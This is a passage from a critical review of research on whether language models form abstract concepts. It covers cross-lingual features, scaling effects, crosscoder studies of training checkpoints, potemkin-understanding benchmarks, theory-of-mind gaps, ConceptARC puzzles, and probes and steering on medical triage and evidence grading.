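Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time. They activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, larger models share more of this circuitry between languages, and the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

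The larger model shares a greater proportion of its features across languages, even though a small model has less room for separate French and Chinese versions of every concept. Perhaps small models rely more on word patterns specific to each language and never form the general concept. But the comparison covers only two models, and the measured proportion also depends on the dictionary used to extract the features. If a larger dictionary splits "largeness" into an English feature and a French one, the proportion falls although the model hasn't changed.

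Training data could matter too. If most of the text is in English, a model might share features across languages because it learned to convert everything into English internally. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested this by training models on different mixtures of English and other languages. Shared features formed even when no language dominated, so they don't require an English majority. The result doesn't settle how much of the difference between the two Claude models is due to their size.

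### Agreement between models

Different models can also come to organize concepts similarly. Xu and colleagues ran their reverse dictionary task on 66 open models besides Llama 3 70B. Models that named the right word for more than 70% of descriptions arranged concepts in much the same way. Those below 50% differed from the better models and from each other. Similarity to Llama 3 70B correlated with accuracy (0.87) and tended to be higher in models with more weights and more training data.

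Weak models could scatter even if they were all approximating the same arrangement of concepts, so the scatter doesn't show that each has a conceptual scheme of its own. Suppose every model's table of similarities is one common pattern plus independent random errors. Two models whose tables each correlate with the pattern at 0.9 will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while two models at 0.5 will correlate at only 0.25. Using Llama 3 70B as the standard also favours models trained on similar text, so a large model with an equally good but different arrangement would score badly.

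### Where size doesn't help

Abstract properties don't always become easier to decode as models grow. Tayebi Arasteh decoded the grade of clinical evidence from six Qwen3 models and got the best AUROC, 0.757, from the smallest, which has 0.6 billion weights. The score fell steadily to 0.704 at 14 billion weights and recovered only partly at 32 billion. Tayebi Arasteh ran the largest models at reduced numerical precision to fit them into memory, but this can't explain the fall, because the models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights all ran at the same precision.

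The size of the probe might explain this result. Activations in the smallest Qwen3 model contain 1,024 numbers, and those in the 14-billion-parameter model contain 5,120. Tayebi Arasteh fitted the same type of probe to the same 14,425 claims for each model. A probe with five times as many adjustable numbers can more easily fit chance patterns in its training examples, which lowers its score on new ones. Reducing all the activations to the same number of dimensions before fitting the probes would test this.

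The probes also relied largely on the wording of the claims, and larger models may keep less of the exact wording in the activation at the last token. The falling score therefore only weakly suggests that larger models represent the strength of evidence less well, but it does show that a larger model does not always give a better probe score.

Deng and colleagues found that the spread of steering success across layers changes with model size, though the change is not clearly for better or worse. They steered each model towards concepts such as "danger" at one layer at a time and recorded how often it mentioned the concept. They measured spread as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If steering works equally well at some fraction of the layers and fails at the rest, the measure equals that fraction. In Qwen3-VL it rose with size from 0.30 to 0.41,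 as if steering had gone from working at 30% of the layers to working at 41%.

Deng and colleagues infer that abstract concepts need the extra layers of large models, and suggest this may explain advanced abilities that appear with scale. Their other results make that doubtful. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, with eight billion weights, had by far the widest spread at 0.732, and Qwen2.5-VL, with seven billion, had the same spread as Qwen3-VL with 32 billion. In one family, the best success rate for abstract concepts fell slightly as the spread grew. If a model sometimes mentions danger without steering, those mentions add the same amount at every layer and raise the measured spread, especially when steering has little effect.

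Chlapanis and colleagues found opposite trends on two tasks in the same 21 models. Larger models came closer to people in their ratings of nouns, but not in their free associations. Neither task has strictly correct answers, so agreement with people stands in for correctness. Generalizing from either task alone would have given the wrong trend for the other.

### How scoring can create a threshold

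An ability can seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score it. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps and a single mistake spoils the answer. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it solves the puzzle with probability p¹⁰. For three models of increasing size, this could give:

| Accuracy per step | Ten-step puzzles solved | Two-step puzzles solved |
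|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

If we mark only the final answers to the ten-step puzzles, the second model seems to have a new ability, although its accuracy on each step is 15 percentage points higher than the first model's. The jump in final answers matters to anyone who needs the puzzles solved, but it isn't evidence that the second model has a representation the first one lacks.

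How much this matters depends on the test. The family problems that Qin and colleagues used require combining only two links, so multiplying the accuracy of each step exaggerates differences much less. A pass mark can still produce a threshold. If "reliable" means 90% correct, a model with 94% accuracy per step scores 88% and fails, while one with 95% scores just over 90% and passes. The plausibility test that Lepori and colleagues used involves a single choice between two sentences, so multiplying accuracies across steps can't explain the gap they found at two billion weights.

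Performance metrics such as AUROC can also hide growth. Suppose a probe's scores for positive and negative texts follow two bell curves of equal width that overlap completely at first, and each increase in model size moves their averages one standard deviation further apart. The AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98. The first increase adds 0.26 and the third only 0.06, although the separation grows equally each time. A concept that is easy to decode in small models may therefore seem to have stopped developing while the separation is still growing.

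The remedy for both problems is to report the final score alongside a graded measure, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer at each step. Testing more model sizes would also help, because even a gradual improvement looks like a jump when one model has 8 billion weights and the next has 70 billion.

### What happens during training

Developers sometimes publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Comparing checkpoints of one model avoids differences in architecture. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used 32 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights to see when features form.

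Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint would produce a new dictionary every time, with no simple way to match up the features. Ge and colleagues instead trained a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. It reconstructs the activation at checkpoint t as

x̂ₜ = bₜ + Σ fᵢ dᵢ,ₜ.

A feature has the same strength fᵢ on a given token at every checkpoint, but its direction dᵢ,ₜ can differ. A sparsity penalty shortens the direction at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help, so the direction's length shows how far the feature has developed. If the direction for "plural subject" has a length near 0 at step 500 and 1 at step 20,000, the feature formed in between. As a check, Ge and colleagues trained ordinary probes to detect the features at each checkpoint. The probes' errors fell as the directions grew longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

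Some features existed in the untrained network and faded during training, which fits the earlier finding that sparse autoencoders find describable features even in random networks. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before then, the models mainly learned how often words and pairs of words occur, and their training loss fell close to the lowest value they could reach using those frequencies alone.

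More complex features tended to peak later. A Claude model rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The correlation between this rating and the time of the peak was 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. The timing was clearer for some simple types. Features that respond to the preceding word formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that recognise a repeated sequence, such as "Alice" recurring after an earlier "Alice Wong", mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

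Ge and colleagues also tested whether the smaller model uses its features. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns developed before features that mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb. At checkpoints throughout training, removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted the model's choice of verb, and keeping only those features largely preserved it. This is evidence that the model formed these features and that they affected its output, but only for subject-verb agreement, which is a much simpler task than tracking a family tree.

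The larger Pythia model is 43 times the size of the smaller one, yet most features began to form at about the same training step in both, so size seems to have had little effect on when this happened. Size may still have affected how many features formed, but the study can't show this because the larger model's dictionary had only a third as many entries as the smaller one's.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used a similar method on three models with about a billion weights each. They estimated how much removing a feature at each checkpoint would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb. In Pythia 1B, accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Ge and colleagues saw most features begin to form during the same period, around step 1,000, or about two billion tokens.

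Many of the features that mattered early in training responded to pieces of words, such as the "-ans" in "vans". A feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers", became important later. Of its combined effect at the three checkpoints, 2% was at one billion training tokens, 68% at four billion and 30% at 286 billion. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features specific to one language gradually gave way to features shared by several. Features therefore seem to become more abstract and more invariant during training, even in a model of fixed size.

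In OLMo 1B, accuracy on agreement mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but Bayazit and colleagues found that the activations for the same sentences kept changing until the last checkpoint, at three trillion tokens. A test of answers alone could not have detected these later changes, though they may have nothing to do with agreement, since the model was still learning everything else.

### Separating size from everything else

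Comparing checkpoints of a single model shows the effect of more training, but not of greater model size. In most comparisons between different models, size, amount of training and data quality all change together. Pythia is unusual because its developers trained models of many sizes under closely matched conditions, but even its largest models are small and old by current standards.

Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot or a reasoning model, can also change the results. In Tayebi Arasteh's study, extra training on medical text had no reliable effect, but probes scored 0.022 lower on models trained to reason at length than on the others. That gap is over 40% of the score difference between the smallest Qwen3 model and the one with 14 billion weights. In a comparison between a small chatbot and a large reasoning model, an effect of post-training could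 therefore look like an effect of size.

### From open models to the frontier

Nearly all the evidence about internal states comes from open models with at most 70 billion weights. The companies behind the leading models of 2026 generally don't publish the models' sizes, so outsiders can't reliably compare them with open models by scale. Chlapanis and colleagues included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but had to estimate their sizes and could test only their answers. The main exception to the reliance on open models is Anthropic's research on its own models. Swaps such as "spider" for "ant" worked more often in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5, but the difference was only 35 against 27 out of 50 questions, which could easily be due to chance.

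Positive results from small models are better evidence about larger models than negative results are. In Qin and colleagues' study, every model that could do the tasks had the same abstract slots. It would be surprising if larger models trained on similar text had nothing similar, although they may also have other mechanisms that matter more. But if a model with one billion weights lacks a general direction for nonsense, that is no reason to think a frontier model lacks one.

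The sizes at which abilities appear are less likely to hold for other models. The figure of ten billion weights comes from particular models trained on particular data, and a smaller model with better training may well have the same abilities.

Reasoning models make it harder to choose where in the text to measure activations. QwQ-32B formed abstract activations for the actions in Mystery Blocksworld while it wrote several thousand tokens of reasoning. Lepori and colleagues, Yuan and Su, and Tayebi Arasteh all measured the activation at the last token of a short text. That method would miss a concept that a model of any size forms only while working on a problem.

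## Defining a concept and applying it: tests of behaviour

Outsiders can't read the activations of most leading models, but anyone can ask these models questions. The answers are the most direct evidence of whether a model applies a concept correctly. They are weaker evidence of how it does so, since a model can answer correctly from memory or a surface cue. A tester can narrow down the explanation by using new cases and testing one concept in several ways. Memorised text is a poor explanation if a model can define a haiku, pick haikus out from other poems and write new ones, though it may be the whole explanation if the model can only recite the definition.

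### Why exams work for people

A concept such as "haiku" applies to endlessly many poems, yet a teacher can test whether a student understands it with a handful of questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, structured ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake every time, so one well-chosen question can reveal it.

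In their framework, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 to every text that is a valid use of the concept and 0 to every other text. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions for which the following is true:

if f is in F and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

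In other words, nobody with one of the usual human misunderstandings can get all the keystone questions right. Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways, by thinking the syllable pattern is 5-8-5 or by thinking any three-line poem counts. Then one question is enough, such as whether a 5-8-5 poem about a traffic jam is a haiku. Both mistakes lead to "yes", so any person who answers "no" understands the concept. But a model that treats every three-line poem about nature as a haiku would also answer "no", because the poem isn't about nature, and would then wrongly accept a 4-6-4 poem about cherry blossom.

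Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the façades known as Potemkin villages. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but misinterprets the concept. Exams written for people are therefore valid tests of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. Similarly, the taxi networks predicted legal turns without having a coherent map.

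The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish that any particular question is a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions in their benchmark, on the grounds that we trust people who can clearly define a haiku to understand haikus. But students memorise definitions they can't use, so a definition is weak evidence of understanding in people too. The researchers also simulated longer exams, which required a correct definition and correct answers to some practical questions. This improved the models' later performance only modestly. However, the researchers counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right, so a single slip was enough to fail, as with the ten-step puzzles.

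### Thirty-two concepts

The benchmark covers 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 that have since been replaced, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, generate new ones and edit existing ones so that the concept did or didn't apply.

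The potemkin rate is the rate of errors on these tasks among concepts the model had defined correctly. For classification, the researchers doubled it so that guessing would score 1:

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong | Lowest and highest share by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | About 28% | 24% and 33% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 23% and 62% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 29% and 52% |

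If a model knows some answers and guesses the others, it gets half of its guesses wrong, so doubling its error rate gives the share it guessed. But the doubling makes classification look like the models' worst task, when they made the fewest errors on it. The researchers scaled only the classification rate, so the 40% rates on the other two tasks are the actual error rates and don't need halving.

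Whether that is a lot depends on how people would do, and the study has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that they think a person who understood the concept would not make. But some tasks are hard for other reasons. In game theory, an outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. One task was to write a 3 × 3 table of payoffs with an exact number of such outcomes and no repeated numbers. A person who knows what Pareto optimality means could easily make a mistake on this task.

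The labels for the psychological biases are another weak point. They come from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists hired through a freelancing site judged whether each writer showed a given bias, and the majority decided. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a boyfriend who worries about his girlfriend's secrecy shows "naive cynicism". But doubtful labels can't explain the whole result. These posts account for 560 of the 2,030 classification answers, and even if the models did no better than guessing on all of them, a rough count leaves an error rate of about 19% on the literary and game-theory questions.

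The scoring may contain errors too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, an online copy of the benchmark, shows individual questions and answers. In one, John and Alexa can each dress up or down for a date, and the model has to make the game symmetric, so that payoffs depend on what the players do and not on who they are. The only asymmetry is that when both dress up, John gets 2 and Alexa gets −3. GPT-4o changed both payoffs to 3, which the benchmark scores as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed both to 2, which also makes the game symmetric, but the benchmark scores it as incorrect. One case doesn't show how common such errors are, but anyone who relies on the exact rates should check more of the scored answers.

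### Do models agree with themselves?

A model that fails these tasks might have a consistent but wrong idea of the concept, or conflicting ideas. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example or a non-example of each concept and then asked them, in a separate conversation, whether it was an example of the concept. Their score was twice the rate of disagreement, so that guessing would again score 1. The average over nine models was 0.22, so models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases.

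The average covers two distinct groups of models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 0.6, while every other model scored below 0.2. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 although it had got about a quarter of the classification questions and half of the edits wrong, which fits a consistent misunderstanding better than an incoherent one. But agreement can also be easy to achieve, because models often write the answer into their examples. One text in the Stanford copy includes a statement that it is a non-example of iterated dominance, the repeated removal of strategies that are always worse than another, so a model could classify it correctly without looking at the payoffs. GPT-4o's answer is still marked wrong, perhaps because it took the question to be whether the text was about iterated dominance.

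In a second automated test, models answered questions from a standard exam, wrote related questions, answered those and then graded the answers. In one case, Claude correctly answered that if your father's grandfather and my mother's grandfather were brothers, we are third cousins, but it rejected this answer when grading. Models' grades differed from what the researchers expected in 31% of cases, or 0.62 after doubling.

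This can overcount potemkins, although Mancoridis and colleagues call it a lower bound because a model that wrongly rejects a correct answer has also misunderstood something. They also had models write slightly wrong answers on purpose and expected the models to reject them, so a model that accidentally wrote a correct answer and then accepted it would wrongly count as having misunderstood the concept. The two tests also give very different results for the same models. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 on the first and 0.66 on the second, so the tests can't both be measuring one general tendency towards incoherence.

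### Absent, incoherent or unused

From these results, Mancoridis and colleagues infer "internal incoherence in concept representations". However, they tested only the models' answers, and several internal causes could produce the same answers. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then wrote lines that didn't rhyme and, when asked, acknowledged that they didn't.

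GPT-4o may have had no internal state for the rhyme scheme and have recited the explanation from memory. It may have had two conflicting states, one for explaining the scheme and another for writing in it. Or it may have had one good representation and not used it while writing. The last explanation seems most likely here, because the model could apply the scheme when checking the result. Writing rhymes also requires planning, since earlier words have to lead to a particular sound.

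Opiełka and colleagues found that a model's most format-independent components are mostly not the ones that drive its answers, which shows that the last explanation is realistic in general. It can also be tested to some extent from the model's behaviour. If a model has the information but fails to use it, showing the model its own answer should help.

### The mouldy crisps

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) applies this test to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. In one story from SimpleToM, an existing benchmark, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps. Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model is asked whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

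Llama 3.1 8B recognised what the character knew in 99.4% of stories but got only 27.5% of the other two questions right. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%. To remind the model, the researchers repeated the first question and the model's answer before asking one of the others.

| Model | Recognises what the character knows | Predicts behaviour | With reminder | Judges whether it was reasonable | With reminder |
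|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.4% | 50.7% | 62.0% | 74.0% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 28.9% | 63.2% | 26.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 100.0% | 69.6% | 74.8% | 3.1% | 17.6% |

A score far below 50% means that Llama usually answers as if Mary knew about the mould, rather than guessing. The reminder closes about half of the gap between recognising her belief and predicting her behaviour, but only about a tenth of the gap between recognising it and judging her. The reminder contains only what the model had already produced itself, so the improvement is good evidence that some failures come from not using available information. It doesn't prove that the model would otherwise have ignored Mary's belief entirely, because the reminder also hints that her belief is relevant.

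A simple bias towards negative answers may explain the contrast between the first and last questions. The character in these stories never knows the hidden fact, so the right answer to the first question is always "No" and the right answer to the last is always "Reasonable". A model with this bias would score very high on the first and very low on the last, much like GPT-OSS-20b, which scored 100% and 3.1%. Adding stories in which Mary has seen the mould would show whether the model recognises beliefs at all. The bias can't explain Llama's failures at predicting behaviour, though, because neither option in those questions is a "no".

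SimpleToM is also an extreme case. On OpenToM, where the questions cover characters' attitudes and then what follows from what they have seen, the gap was at most 8.5 percentage points. On DynToM, which tracks beliefs over five scenes, Qwen did better on questions about how beliefs change than on the easier ones about a single scene. A reminder can also have little effect. When Saxena and colleagues gave Llama a table of the characters' correct mental states, its accuracy on DynToM rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%. The model must have lacked something besides the information in the table, such as the ability to compare states over time. The researchers leave open how much of the gap reflects missing abilities, and they tested only models with 7 to 20 billion weights.

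### New puzzles about old concepts

Definitions and simple stories are common in training data. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) avoids this problem with puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 100 such puzzles for each of 16 concepts. For "inside and outside", one puzzle might require recolouring the shapes inside a container, and another removing the pixels between two lines. An independent annotator identified the intended concept in 96.75% of the puzzles.

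They tested open models that reason at length before answering. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the test grids right. It did well on "centre" (83%) and "above and below" (73%), but poorly on "order" (40%), "same and different" (36%) and "count" (33%). Puzzles about order and sameness require the model to compare several objects, so they test relations more directly than puzzles about finding the centre. The low score for counting is harder to interpret, because these puzzles show the count as coloured bars laid over the grid, an unusual format that may itself be difficult.

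Each puzzle has ten test grids, so we can check whether a model that solves one can solve the others. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid in 93.21% of puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%. Mondorf and colleagues conclude that models don't apply rules reliably. But if the model either applied the right rule to all ten grids of a puzzle or solved none of them, both figures would be about 63%. If the same successes were spread at random over all the grids, it would solve at least one in almost every puzzle and all ten in only 1%. The result lies between these extremes, so the model has learned something specific to many puzzles, even if it is often only part of the rule.

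The model may also have had the whole rule but failed the grid because of a slip, since one wrong cell is enough to fail. Scoring each cell separately would help distinguish such slips from a wrong rule.

Good performance on a set of puzzles doesn't require any concepts from outside that set. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network, with only 18 million weights, from scratch on these puzzles. Given 24 examples per puzzle, it got 77.4% of the test grids right, more than any of the language models did with three. The language models' scores are more impressive because they had no such training on these particular puzzles. They averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31% on the new puzzles. Some of that difference may come from having seen the old puzzles in training, and some from the new ones being harder.

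Mondorf and colleagues measured how often two puzzles with the same label produce more similar activations in a model than two with different labels; chance would be 50%. In Qwen3.5-27B, the figure reached 73.4% for operations such as moving or recolouring, and was 64.5% at the same layer for concepts such as "inside and outside". When they compared only puzzles with similar-looking grids, the figure for operations fell only slightly, to 71.6%. The model's activations seem to group puzzles more by operation than by the concept that determines where to apply it. The researchers point out that this is a correlation and doesn't show that the model uses this grouping.

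### Languages nobody speaks

Success is most informative when familiar wording would lead a model to the wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to four models without giving any examples. They tested one of the models both with and without written reasoning. They set out to refute a strong version of the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", systems that merely recombine patterns of words.

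The simplest task uses letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". When GPT-4o was given a list of these pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, the pairs made up 0.2% of the letter pairs in a typical story. When it was told that they were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, they made up 57%. Both prompts listed the pairs, so just seeing them can't explain the difference. In another task, models had to add an irrelevant second verb to every verb. When also told that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less similar verbs, although English text usually puts related words together.

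Translation was harder. In one task, the endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" mark the past, present and future in the first language, but the future, past and present in the second, so a model that copies "-qw" turns the past into the future. The model has to combine about 15 such rules. All the models came closer to the right answer than random strings did, but this is weak evidence, since copying a few correct pieces would be enough. Qwen3 sometimes matched the answer exactly when it reasoned in writing, which is much better evidence. A search of several large training datasets for phrases from the tasks and answers found almost nothing, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them.

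In a second translation task, the answer could not contain any characters from the instructions, so "two" had to become "2". On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with written reasoning had a median score of 0.65. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0. These results are good evidence that some models can follow a new combination of abstract rules. They don't show that Qwen3 holds all the rules in its activations at once, because written reasoning lets it apply one rule at a time and read the result back.

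Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer could mean either that the model has no representation of a rule or that it can't retrieve and apply it. The two versions of Qwen3, with and without written reasoning, have the same weights, yet the version without it scored no higher than GPT-4o on the second translation task. That failure can't mean that the weights lack what the task requires, but the rules may still have been missing from the model's activations when it answered. Finding out would require probes and interventions on the same questions.

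## Internal states against performance in specialised fields

Some researchers run probes and interventions on the same cases they use to test a model's answers. Several of these studies are about medicine, where experts can identify the right answer and mistakes matter. The researchers often conclude that a model's activations contain knowledge that its answers don't show. Before accepting this, we have to rule out that the probe detected a surface cue, that the question was unfair, or that the researchers marked a good answer wrong.

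### Missed hazards in medical triage

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 400 short messages and notes about patients. Three doctors judged that 144 described a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and that 256 didn't. The researchers asked Qwen 2.5 7B to assess each case and recommend an action. A program then counted a case as flagged if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this measure, the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and raised 40 false alarms.

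A linear probe on the same model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the 45.1% from 98.2% and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal knowledge and its output.

But AUROC depends only on how the cases are ranked, while the detection rate also depends on how alarming a case must be before the model recommends urgent action. A model that ranked every case perfectly but recommended urgent action only for the 65 most alarming would have an AUROC of 1 and a detection rate of 45.1%. Too high a threshold can't be the whole explanation here, because that model would raise no false alarms and the tested model raised some.

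For a fairer comparison, we can calculate an AUROC for the replies too. For yes-or-no answers, this is the average of the share of hazards flagged and the share of harmless cases not flagged, or (0.451 + 0.844)/2 = 0.65. The gap between the probe and the replies is then 0.33 instead of 0.53. The gap in accuracy is similar, with the probe right in 96% of cases and the replies in 70%.

Some of the remaining gap comes from the program that scored the replies. It missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider" because it searched for "your doctor". A better list of phrases raised the detection rate to 72.9% and cut missed hazards from 79 to 39, so about half of the original misses may have been scoring errors. The better list may also count more false alarms, so the higher detection rate doesn't show exactly how much of the gap closed. Both lists may count some good replies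 as misses, because 21 of the 132 hazards a doctor wrote for the study concerned privacy, and a sensible reply to a privacy problem need not mention a doctor or an emergency.

### Could the probe have detected the source?

A doctor wrote 200 of the cases for the study, and 132 of these were hazards. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and only 12 were hazards. A probe could therefore do well just by recognising the doctor's style. If it called every doctor-written case a hazard and every real message harmless, it would correctly label 132 of the 144 hazards and 188 of the 256 harmless cases, giving an AUROC of (0.917 + 0.734)/2 = 0.83.

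Basu and colleagues tested the probe only on all 400 cases together, not within each source, which would have checked whether the source explains its performance. Their figures still limit how much the source can explain. Pairing each hazard with each harmless case gives 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs, and the probe ranked all but about 680 of them correctly. The doctor wrote both cases in 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs, and the probe would have ranked about 92% of these correctly even if they included every mistake. For the 2,256 pairs of real messages, the same reasoning guarantees only about 70%.

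So the probe must have detected something besides the source, at least in the doctor-written cases. The model's replies did badly on the same cases, flagging 47% of the hazards and 32% of the harmless cases under the original scoring, an AUROC of 0.57. The gap between activations and replies therefore remains after controlling for source, though better scoring would narrow it.

It is less clear whether the probe detected danger or only words that often accompany it. The AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0, the earliest layer tested, and later layers added only 0.018. At layer 0 a network has had little chance to combine words, and the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens, so the result is close to a list of the words in the text. A classifier trained on word counts alone would show how much of the score depends on the language model.

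### Trying to correct the misses

Basu and colleagues also tried four ways of changing a model's internal states to make it detect more hazards. The first used Steerling-8B, a model designed with a layer of 33,732 labelled medical concepts that users can adjust. In the other three, the researchers used Qwen and either set features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to chosen values or added a direction to the activations at layer 22 or 23. Steerling's counts cover only the doctor-written cases. Every "random" result comes from an equivalent change to random concepts, features or directions.

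| Change | Missed hazards then detected | Detected hazards then missed | Same counts for a random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hazard concepts set to zero (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 and 29 |
| 20 SAE features set to their average for detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 and 0 |
| Direction added at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | Not reported |
| Direction added at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 and 7 |
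| Direction added at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run |

The Steerling result looks like the effect of disturbing the model at random. The best setting switched the hazard concepts off, which should make a model miss more hazards, and random concepts worked about as well. The selected concepts in the concept layer were also almost as active for missed hazards (0.051 on average) as for detected ones (0.053). The researchers ran their probes only on Qwen, so this experiment can't show that Steerling had knowledge it failed to use.

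The SAE result is weak evidence too. Basu and colleagues trained the SAE on 62,662 activations from the 400 cases, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. An average of 1,455 features were active on each token, compared with fewer than 300 in Anthropic's much larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Almost a quarter of the features were statistically associated with hazards, so the association is weak evidence of what any one of them represents. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the intervention. But intervening on random features or at double strength had no effect either, so perhaps the intervention hardly altered the activations. Measuring how much the activations changed would settle this.

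The direction at layer 23 did best. At strength 5 it gained ten detections overall, while a random direction lost six. At strength 1 neither gained any. That strength may have been too low, since the direction had a length of 1, while each activation contains 3,584 numbers and would have a length of about 60 if each number were about 1 in size.

Even the best result is weak evidence about whether the model uses a concept of danger, because the researchers calculated the steering direction by subtracting the average activation for missed hazards from the average for detected ones, rather than by comparing harmless cases with hazardous ones. About half of the "missed" hazards were apparently scored as missed because the replies used different phrasing, so the direction may partly represent the difference between "contact the patient's provider" and "call your doctor". Some of the 19 corrections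 may also be changes of phrasing. This scoring problem could bias the measured effects if steering changes the phrasing, although the researchers argue that it doesn't because it affects steered and unsteered replies alike. The table also leaves out the 256 harmless cases, where a push towards urgent advice could cause false alarms.

### The strength of medical evidence

Tayebi Arasteh looked in 22 models for the strength of evidence behind a claim. This property is more abstract than danger, because a claim can be true with little support, or strongly supported and later turn out to be false. Probes for the four grades of evidence, from "high" to "very low", had a median AUROC of 0.718.

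When asked for the grade directly, the median model that gave usable answers was right 22% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing and 47% for the probe. Six of the 22 models gave no usable answers without worked examples.

However, 25% is too low a baseline for the probe. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 were "low", so always answering "low" would be right 48.5% of the time, slightly more often than the median probe. The probe could learn how common each grade was from thousands of training examples, while the models were given at most eight examples. Rank correlation is a better comparison because knowing which grade is most common doesn't improve it. The median correlation with the true grades was 0.34 for the probe's scores and −0.03 for the models' stated grades, or 0.08 with worked examples.

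The grades may be the larger problem. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, a database of reports on medical trials, and their grades depended on how each trial's estimated risk of bias ranked against the others in the database. The models saw only a sentence about the trial's findings. A specialist could hardly tell from that sentence whether the trial ranked in the top quarter or the middle half, so the models' failure to tell doesn't show that they were withholding anything.

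Tayebi Arasteh also ran more controls than most probing studies do:

| Control | Result (AUROC) |
|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the words | 0.789, better than the probe's 0.718 |
| Words and activations together | 0.056 lower than words alone, with no gain in any model |
| Classifier that sees only length, hedging and word frequency | 0.113 lower than the probe |
| Probe within a single source | 0.599 |
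| Probe on an unfamiliar grading system | 0.520, against 0.531 with shuffled labels |
| Probe on unfamiliar medical topics | Median of 0.580, but from 0.387 to 1.000 by topic |
| Predicting whether a claim is true from the grade direction | 0.504 |

The probe's failure on an unfamiliar grading system is the most damaging result. Public health bodies and Trialstreamer grade evidence by different rules, but a general representation of evidence strength should still help rank claims under either. The probe had apparently learned the vocabulary of particular sources. The topic scores fit this explanation, since they were highest where a topic's claims came mostly from one source.

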